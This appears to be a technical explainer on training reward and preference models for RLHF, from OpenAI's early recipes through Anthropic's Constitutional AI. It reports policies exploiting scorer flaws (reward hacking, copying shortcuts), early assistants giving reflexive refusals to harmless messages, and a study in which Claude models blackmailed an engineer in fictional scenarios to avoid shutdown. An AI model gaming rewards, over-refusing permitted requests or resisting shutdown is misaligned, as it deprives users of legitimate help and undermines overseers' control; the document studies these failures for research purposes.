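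Contractors watched two short clips and picked the one in which "better things happen". They could also call a tie, which gave the pair a soft label of 0.5, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds.

The reward model gave a number to each time step, based on the robot's state and action or on the last four frames of the game. To compare two clips, the researchers added up the numbers in each:

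r(clip) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 0.05 + 0.9 · sigmoid(r(clip 1) − r(clip 2))

Each Atari clip had 25 steps. A contractor who preferred one clip of Pong didn't say which steps mattered, but over thousands of clips, the network could learn that the preferred ones tended to include the ball passing the opponent's paddle. The network then gave the policy a reward at every step. Comparing the clips' total rewards was fair because both clips in a pair had the same length. If the lengths had differed, a small positive reward at each step would have favored the longer clip.

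The constants in the second formula allow for careless answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either choice never falls below 5%, and no pair can have a loss above 3.0. This limits the effect of wrong labels. If the model scores one clip 8 points higher but the label favors the other, the plain Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores towards the label with a weight of almost 1, while this version does so with a weight of only 0.006. But the push is just as weak when the label is right and the model is wrong.

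The reward model averaged the outputs of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. For robotics, each network had two layers of 64 units. To choose which pairs of clips to show the contractors, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. They hoped to get more information from each answer, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. None of the three later recipes averaged several reward models.

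With 700 comparisons from people, the agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents trained on the real reward. The Atari results were mixed. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score, because random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car and people also rewarded progress towards it.

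The method was mainly meant to teach behavior for which nobody has a reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time. They estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The reward model worked much worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In one test on Pong, with a simulated annotator, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it sometimes repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips came from an unskilled agent, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep comparing clips as the policy changes.

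*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations. The policy first imitated an expert and then improved using a learned reward. This approach helped in games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

### One score for a whole text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. In two tasks, the model continued book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in two others it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a randomly initialised linear head. Annotators picked the best of four texts, and the reward model trained on these choices for one pass through the data, using the softmax loss described earlier and a learning rate of 1.77 × 10⁻⁵.

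The reward model now gave one score to the complete text instead of scoring each step and adding up the scores. Ziegler and colleagues don't discuss this change in detail, but it suits text because annotators saw the whole continuation or summary, whereas the Atari clips were fragments of a much longer game. Summing a separate score for each token would also require handling differences in text length.

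The change gave the policy less guidance. An Atari agent received a learned reward at every step, but the language model received one only after writing a summary of up to 75 tokens. The reinforcement learning algorithm then had to determine which tokens were responsible for the reward. The KL penalty can still apply at every token, as Ouyang and colleagues later described for InstructGPT, because it depends only on the two models' token probabilities.

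The style tasks needed little data. Annotators preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's for 88% of the excerpts on the cheerful task and 86% on the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy for the cheerful task with a reward from a classifier of Amazon reviews, which predicted whether a text was positive. Annotators preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so human choices worked better than an existing measure even for a quality as simple as cheerfulness.

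Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, which would have saved computation. They couldn't make it work, because the policy trained on 2 million texts while the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples. Training long enough to keep the scores accurate made the network overfit those examples.

### Online data collection and copied summaries

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected new choices while the policy trained, so that the reward model would keep up with the policy's changing output. They trained a reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times during reinforcement learning. Each retraining started from the original language model with a new random head and used all the labels collected so far. They requested labels more often early on, so that three-quarters of the labels planned for this stage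 would arrive by its halfway point.

Annotators preferred summaries from a policy trained on 60,000 labels collected during training to those from a policy trained on the same number collected beforehand. The results table gives a preference rate of 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Online collection made no difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between training runs and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

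Annotators preferred the online policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Annotators slightly preferred a baseline that took the first three sentences to the policy's summaries.

The researchers instructed annotators to penalise false statements but not copying. Copying made it easy for the policy to be accurate, and the researchers found that 26 of 30 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. They also suspected that some annotators worked faster by checking mainly whether the text appeared in the source. The reward model then learned this shortcut, and the policy exploited it.

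Online collection made this hard to catch. By the time a quality check identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Online collection also made the software harder to debug, because labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran at the same time, and a fault in one stopped the others. Ziegler and colleagues decided that future projects should collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

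An earlier version of the project had asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the improving policy.

### The run with the wrong sign

During the work on cheerful continuations, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This normally produces gibberish. If the complete reward changes sign, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from the reference policy, and the policy soon stops writing natural language. However, the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't write out the calculation, but two reversals of this kind would fit what happened:

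−[r(x, y) + β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The learned score was negated, but the penalty still kept the text close to natural language, so the policy learned to write fluent text that the reward model scored as low as possible.

The instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the policy soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed the problem only after the run had finished. Further labelling couldn't have corrected the policy, because the lower annotators rated such text, the more reward it received.

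Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting every annotator stop the run, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. A developer can also catch this fault before training by passing one plainly good response and one plainly bad one through the complete reward code, including the penalty, and checking that the good one receives the higher reward. Checking the reward model alone would have missed the problem, because the model was working properly.

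### A better reward model for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries and changed how they collected labels. They sent comparisons to annotators in large batches and, between batches, retrained the reward model on all the data collected so far. They also trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checked their work. Annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

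On a subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On another subset, taking the majority answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But the team usually collected only one answer per comparison, to cover more summaries. Filtering the data generally didn't help. Leaving out comparisons that annotators felt unsure about made the reward model less accurate, even though these comparisons were less useful than the others.

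Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by adding a randomly initialized linear head to a language model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. They trained it to predict the log-odds that people would prefer one summary to another, using batches of 64 comparisons and one pass through the data. The learning rate was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Results varied with the order of the data and the head's initial weights, so they trained each model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best.

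To measure the effect of scale, OpenAI trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. Over the full ranges, this adds up to about 3% from more data and 11% from larger models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single annotator.

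The reward model was sensitive to some important details. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, annotators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model also handled some unusual inputs poorly, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58% of tests.

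The policy still improved a lot despite these weaknesses. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size trained only on examples. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 65% after the researchers corrected for the length of its summaries. This comparison was a fairly good sign of quality, unlike the earlier one with human-written summaries, because the annotators' judgments matched the researchers' much more closely.

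### Optimising the scorer too far

A policy that optimised the summary scores too strongly produced worse summaries. Stiennon and colleagues give examples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the reference policy. Its summaries were long and full of odd phrases, although they still gave the gist of the post. The policies used for the main results had divergences of only 14 and 18, with β at 0.05. The over-optimisation experiment used an earlier reward model, so the exact point at which quality starts to fall doesn't carry over to the final reward model.

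Training the policy also made its summaries harder to rank. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with annotators on about 70% of pairs from the supervised model but only 62% of pairs from the policy trained with its scores. Part of the drop may reflect errors that the policy had exploited. But annotators also agreed with each other less often, with agreement falling from about 71% to 60%, so the summaries had probably become more alike in quality too. A fall in reward model accuracy during training therefore doesn't prove over-optimisation by itself, and is best compared with how well people agree on the same pairs.

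### Starting the value function from the reward model

In the 2019 method, the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because early updates to the value function could damage the pretrained policy. In their tests, separate networks reached a higher reward but needed more memory.

Because the value function was a separate network, the researchers could initialize it as a copy of the reward model. At the last token, the copy already predicts the correct value, apart from the KL penalty. It must then be trained to predict the final score at earlier tokens, where the reward model's outputs were not trained. InstructGPT also initialized its value function from the reward model, which influenced the choice of a smaller reward model.

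### InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the requests that OpenAI's customers typed into its online test interface. Among the prompts used for the reward model, 46% asked for original text, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for summaries. Annotators wrote some of the prompts, particularly at the beginning, when customers submitted few instructions. The researchers used at most 200 prompts from each customer and never split a customer's prompts between the training and test data.

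The meaning of the scores depended on the labelling instructions. While collecting training data, the researchers told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this priority for the final evaluation. A reward model that correctly followed its training data could therefore give a high score to a helpful answer that the evaluators would mark down as harmful.

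Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had kept the policy, reward model and value function the same size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but Ouyang's team rejected it because its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value function, and because it would have greatly increased the computation that PPO required.

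If all four networks in PPO were the size of the largest policy, 175 billion parameters, they would have 700 billion in total. Using a reward model and a value function with 6 billion parameters each reduces this to 362 billion. The smaller value function also needs less memory for gradients and optimizer state, because PPO updates it during training.

In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at many learning rates and led to policies as strong as those from larger reward models. Ouyang and colleagues report this in one sentence and give no figures for the policies, so it is weak evidence that larger reward models have no benefit. It does support their narrower judgment that a better validation loss didn't justify the additional compute and instability.

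OpenAI trained the final reward model for one pass over the data, with a learning rate that started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that by the end. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but additional passes quickly led to overfitting and a visibly worse validation loss.

The paper's main text describes a reward model built from the supervised fine-tuned model. According to the appendix, however, the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. Starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results. In later tests by Malik and colleagues, base models were clearly worse, so the choice may matter more with today's instruction-tuned models.

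Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among supervised models. The validation loss of these models began to rise after one pass through the example answers, but their reward scores and people's ratings of them continued to improve. The team therefore trained for 16 passes and selected the final models by reward score, which predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did. As a result, errors in the reward model could affect the policy before reinforcement learning began.

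People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These gains can't be attributed to the reward model alone, because the training also used example answers and mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into reinforcement learning.

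### What outsiders can reproduce

Ziegler and colleagues released code for training with labels collected beforehand, some of their labels, and a smaller GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues released all 64,832 of their summary comparisons and code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues announced the release of the models' answers on public benchmarks. Those answers aren't enough to retrain the reward model, so a developer can follow the published settings but needs comparisons from another source.

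The InstructGPT paper describes OpenAI's practice in early 2022. Its model size, learning rate and single pass over the training data are useful starting points for an experiment, but they aren't evidence of how OpenAI trains reward models for its current systems.

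## Anthropic's preference models from 2021 to Constitutional AI

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2017 and 2019 recipes, later worked on similar models at Anthropic. Anthropic calls a reward model trained on comparisons a preference model, and it published three recipes in 2021 and 2022. They use the same kind of network and pairwise loss as OpenAI's later recipes, with a scalar head at the final token. Most of the changes are in where the comparisons come from.

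### Comparisons against imitation

Askell and colleagues first tested whether a model learns more from comparisons than from good examples. In imitation learning, the simpler alternative, a language model trains only on the better response in each pair. This model can also rank responses by the average log-probability it gives to their tokens.

The researchers trained both kinds of model on nine tasks, in sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Six tasks were binary, meaning that each response is either right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. The other three were ranked, meaning that responses vary in quality, as summaries do. The preference models were much more accurate than the imitation models on the ranked tasks, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger, but the two methods performed about equally well on the binary tasks.

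A likely reason is that imitation wastes ranked data. The developer must either train on only the best responses, which leaves few examples, or teach the model to copy mediocre ones. With comparisons, the developer can use mediocre responses without training the model to imitate them.

The line between the two kinds of task is partly a matter of judgment. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a described event, marks one option as correct, but Askell and colleagues counted it as ranked. The coding result may also depend on the amount of data. Their imitation models had already been trained on a great deal of Python, whereas in a study of maths problems with far fewer training examples, a model that scored answers as right or wrong gained more from extra data than imitation did.

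### Pretraining on public votes

Comparisons of model responses are expensive to collect, but websites hold millions of similar judgments. Askell and colleagues therefore added a stage between ordinary language model training and training on the final comparisons. They called it preference model pretraining and built its data from three public sources:

| Source | Text treated as better | Training pairs |
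|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | The answer with more votes, with a bonus if the questioner accepted it | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The section after an editor reversed suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

For Stack Exchange, the researchers scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the questioner had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, the same as an unaccepted answer with 15, so the two can't form a pair. The logarithm keeps small differences in popularity from counting as differences in quality.

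Training made one pass through the web data at a tenth of the learning rate used for language model pretraining, then moved to the final comparisons at a hundredth of the language model rate. With only 500 final pairs, training on the web data first clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. The web data helped even when it had little obvious connection to the final task.

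### Converting rankings into good and bad

The extra stage worked better after the researchers converted each web comparison, A > B, into two new ones:

```
GOOD:A > BAD:A
BAD:B  > GOOD:B
```

The two texts in each new pair are identical except for the label at the front. The model has to score A higher with the label "GOOD" than with "BAD", and B higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". Unlike the original pair, the new pairs never require it to score A above B.

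This conversion raised accuracy on the final tasks by an average of 5 points with 500 final pairs and 2 points with 5,000, though the gain varied considerably between tasks. The converted dataset contains twice as many pairs, so extra training could explain part of the gain if the models made one pass through each version.

Askell and colleagues suggest that ranked data teaches the model too specific a scale of quality. For example, if Reddit users vote a witty comment above a dull but accurate one, a model trained on that ranking may have to reverse it when it later learns to judge summaries. Labels of good and bad teach a less specific scale, so the model has less to unlearn.

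The researchers tested this explanation with 676 artificial symbols, each made of two capital letters, which they put in a random order. The final task was to learn this order from comparisons. Before that, they trained different models on versions of the order in which they had swapped 10, 40, 160 or 640 randomly chosen pairs of symbols. For another model, this earlier training used only labels that marked the top half of the correct order as good and the bottom half as bad.

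The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more comparisons a model needed to learn the correct one. Pretraining on a heavily scrambled ranking was worse than no pretraining. The good and bad labels helped about as much as a moderately scrambled ranking.

The experiment supports the claim that a conflicting ranking does harm, but it is a weaker test of converting rankings into good and bad labels. Its labels came from the correct order, so they were accurate, though coarse. On real web data, the labels come from the same votes as the ranking and can conflict with the final task in the same way. A closer test would have converted the scrambled rankings into labels and compared the two.

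### Why the scorer also had to predict text

During the extra stage, the models also continued to learn ordinary next-token prediction on the better text in each pair. The full loss was

loss = λ · (pairwise loss) + μ · (next-token loss on the better text)

with λ and μ both set to 1. To see which part mattered, Askell and colleagues pretrained models with each loss alone and with both, then trained all of them in the same way on the final task.

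| Loss in the extra stage | Result on the final task, compared with skipping the stage |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | About the same |
| Pairwise loss only | Better with few final pairs, worse with more |
| Both | Consistently better |

They hypothesize that the pairwise loss alone lets the model rely on superficial cues, such as a text's length or the frequency of certain words. These cues may predict votes on one website but fail on another task. Predicting the text forces the network to keep richer information about language. The experiment shows that combining the two losses works, but it doesn't show that superficial cues are the reason.

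In another variation, the researchers replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. This helped much more on HellaSwag and somewhat more on summaries, but results on ethics questions were mixed. HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries were machine-written, so the model may have gained partly by learning to recognise machine-written text. Whether text is machine-written would be a poor guide to quality in reinforcement learning, because the policy is itself a language model and writes every response.

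An instruction-tuned checkpoint may already have some of the benefit of this stage, because it has learned from many examples of good responses. Askell and colleagues started from plain language models, so their results don't directly predict the gains from starting with an instruction-tuned one.

### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) next applied this method to a general chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held conversations with language models and chose between two responses at every turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. For training, the less harmful response in each red-teaming pair counted as the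 better one.

The responses came from increasingly capable models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to act as if it had read a prompt full of example conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, showing the best of several responses as scored by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
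| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | None |

Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for their agreement with the researchers. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% on a subset of OpenAI's summary comparisons. The workers rarely checked facts and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

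The preference models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Each went through the extra stage on web comparisons and then made one pass through the new data. For models trained on helpfulness alone, accuracy roughly followed the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 point and doubling the model adds about half a point. OpenAI's summarisation experiments gave a similar figure for data but 1.8 points for size. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy rose unevenly with size, so the formula is no guide to other datasets.

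On a separate set of comparisons written by Anthropic researchers, the best preference model chose the better response 86% of the time. Its most confident mistakes concerned honesty. In the worst case, it scored a polished but subtly incorrect explanation of US presidential elections far above an admission of not knowing.

### The conflict between the two goals

A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons performed much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense for a request such as how to rob a bank, because the response that best fulfils the request is also the most harmful, and a model trained only on helpfulness will score it well above the alternatives.

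Training on both datasets largely solved the problem for the preference model, which can learn to judge a response differently depending on the request. Larger models did this more easily. Because the data contained fewer harmlessness comparisons, Bai and colleagues tried giving them more weight in the loss. A weight of 2 or 3 produced the best average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the weight to 10 increased the helpfulness error rate by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

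The policy was harder to fix. In early runs, it gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy when users expressed slight displeasure. Its harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise.

Bai and colleagues trace this to the red-teaming task. A flat refusal is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score. A better response might explain the objection and try to talk the user out of the plan, but the data contained few examples of this. Workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the model rarely saw a good way of handling a harmful request. Including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning reduced the problem. The researchers recommend that future projects have workers choose the better response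 even when the request is harmful.

### Weekly updates

Preference models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little training data. To address this, Bai and colleagues had workers compare responses from the latest policies, added these comparisons to the old data, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

Anthropic's researchers called the method online, but each preference model stayed fixed while a policy trained, unlike in the 2019 version by Ziegler and colleagues. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they showed workers several versions of the policy at once.

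The final preference model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from the original language model, 70% on those from best-of-n sampling and 67% on those from the trained policies. As responses improve, the differences between them become harder to judge.

To check that the newer data was better and not just more plentiful, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings, one using about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses and the other using about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. A third of its comparisons came from best-of-n sampling, so the result supports collecting data from better models in general but doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates.

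### Two preference models to detect over-optimisation

To detect over-optimisation without new human labels, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained the policy on scores from one model (the training scorer) and used the other (the test scorer) only to measure the results.

The two scorers gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the training scorer began to give the policy clearly higher scores than the test scorer did, a sign that the policy was exploiting mistakes specific to the training scorer. Small preference models were easier to exploit. When the researchers matched the scorer's size to the policy's, the runs with smaller scorers eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter test scorer.

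The method requires each model to train on half the data, and it can't detect mistakes shared by both models. If workers in both halves liked responses with broken links, both models will give those responses high scores. The models' scores also need a common zero before they can be compared, so the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a separate set of responses.

When workers compared versions of the policy from different points in training, their judgments showed less improvement than the preference model had predicted. Much of this gap arose because the predictions were based on single responses to existing conversations, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the policies. Scores and human judgments are therefore best compared on the same conversations.

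Over-optimisation remains a problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that in both tasks it studied, training on a reward model alone kept raising its score while performance on outside benchmarks fell. The paper's remedy is to have another language model inspect the policy's responses during training and write penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seems to encourage.

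### A very small KL penalty

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used PPO on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 that a language model had written. They set the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.05 in OpenAI's main summarisation runs. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

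For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence. The researchers explain this by considering small changes to the policy. A change of size δ raises the reward in proportion to δ and the KL divergence in proportion to δ², so the gain in reward is proportional to √KL. A developer can use this relationship to forecast roughly how far a policy must move to reach a given score, but not whether people will like the result.

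### Labels from a language model

The third recipe removed people from the harmlessness comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles and had a language model apply them. They wanted to state the goal more simply and visibly than tens of thousands of human choices could, and they wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading difficult questions.

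Constitutional AI starts with supervised training. A model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model had generated the rest. The helpful model then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones, produced the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

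This policy then wrote two responses to each of the harmful prompts. Another language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The text ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words.

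Suppose the feedback model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.45 and "(B)" 0.15, with the rest going to other words. Dividing each by their sum of 0.60 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The preference model then trains on a soft label of 0.75 for response A, which corresponds to a target gap of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, between the two responses' scores. These soft labels led to much better results than marking the likelier response as the winner. Bai and colleagues suspect that the feedback model's probabilities were already fairly accurate. Drawing from all 16 principles also produced a more robust preference model than using the same principle for every pair.

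### Clamping labels after step-by-step reasoning

In a second version, the feedback model generated step-by-step reasoning before choosing. This improved its accuracy on a test of 438 comparisons but made its probabilities less useful. The reasoning usually ended with a choice of the better response, so the model then gave that response's letter a probability close to 1, even when the choice was doubtful.

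Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest limit. The table shows the effect on a label of 0.98:

| Permitted range | Label used for training | Target gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping the labels to 20–80% slightly improved the results, and clamping them to 40–60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Since the 40–60% range puts nearly every label at 0.4 or 0.6, it works much like label smoothing, keeping the feedback model's choice but discarding its confidence.

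Clamping may also change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The human helpfulness labels only recorded which response was preferred, so training on them can keep widening the gap between scores, while training on the clamped harmlessness labels stops widening it at 0.41. A developer who mixes hard and soft labels should check whether one goal dominates the reward.

### The mixed preference model and its results

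Anthropic trained the final preference model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so a language model supplied about 57% of the labels. Anthropic then ran reinforcement learning with the same settings it had used for its earlier assistant.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The version with step-by-step reasoning seemed slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful than the version without it. The policies were almost never evasive.

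This comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. The workers who made the final judgments had instructions to prefer a thoughtful objection to an evasive response if both were equally harmless, and the new principles shared that goal. The workers who had earlier supplied the human training labels had no such instruction, and their choices probably rewarded evasion. The result shows that AI labels can train a good harmlessness scorer, but not that they are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

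Too much reinforcement learning made some policies overly harsh with users and led others to add stock reassurances to most responses, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of data collection.

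### How the recipes differ from OpenAI's

InstructGPT, Anthropic's human-feedback assistant and Constitutional AI appeared in the same year, which makes them easy to compare:

| | InstructGPT | Human-feedback assistant | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels | No separate dataset | Human choices | AI probabilities |
| Form of human judgments | Rankings of four to nine responses | Choices between two | Choices between two, for helpfulness only |
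| Largest scorer used | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion | 52 billion |
| Policy's starting point | Trained on human-written answers | Trained to imitate its own behavior with a long prompt | Trained on its own revised answers |

Anthropic's preference models also had an extra stage of training on web comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned from public datasets only as a language model, before it was trained to score responses. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning, but the larger versions of its assistant still matched or outperformed the original language model on most standard tests.

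The rest of the design is much the same, including the single pass through the comparisons and the use of PPO. Constitutional AI still uses a scalar preference model to score the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. The feedback model only labels a fixed set of pairs beforehand, which are used to train the preference model.

### Preference models in Anthropic's later work

Anthropic still uses a preference model in RLHF, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Crowdworkers also still choose between responses. *Anthropic*, an online summary of the company's role in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "preference selection" among their tasks. Anthropic could use these choices to train a scalar model or for other purposes, such as evaluation.

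Kutasov and colleagues describe a case where the preference model worked badly. They wanted to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that a language model judge had approved because Claude did not take the harmful option. This lowered the rate of harmful behavior from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the preference model's score worked even less well.

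Their explanation is that the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in such situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, reports that most alignment training for the Claude 4 models used chat-based RLHF data in which the model never used tools, while the evaluation had the model acting on its own with access to tools. This difference makes the explanation plausible.

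The experiment used the preference model to select examples for supervised training, so it gives only indirect evidence of how well the scores work as rewards. Anthropic has since added documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, better example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning environments. In one experiment, adding tool descriptions and varied instructions to ordinary harmlessness conversations improved behavior in the fictional scenarios, even though the conversations never required the tools.

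## Checking a trained reward model before using it

A reward model can predict its annotators' choices well and still produce scores that train a policy badly. It makes sense to start with checks that need only held-out comparisons, then move to those that need new responses, and leave trial optimisation until last because it takes the most resources.

### Accuracy and annotator agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. A result near 50% usually means there is a bug, such as a score read from padding or a mismatched template. A result of 95% on ordinary human comparisons is also suspicious, because people don't agree that often. Test pairs may have leaked into the training data, or some quirk of data collection may reveal which response was chosen.

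A useful yardstick for a reward model's accuracy is how often annotators agree with each other, which was 72.6% of the time for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the held-out group and using three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that most of what the models learned also applied to other annotators. A much larger drop would suggest that they had learned the habits of individual annotators. But all five groups came from one screened team, so the experiment didn't test how well the scores match the preferences of users in general.

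A reward model that matches annotator agreement may still have room to improve. By the estimate given with the pairwise loss, a perfect scorer could match about 84% of InstructGPT's labels if every pair were equally hard. The limit would be lower if annotators were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. On the split pairs, two annotators would agree half the time and no model could be right more often than that, so agreement and the best possible accuracy would both be 72.5%. An accuracy of 72.4% could therefore be close to the best possible or more than 11 points below it. Collecting ten labels for each of a few hundred pairs would show which case applies.

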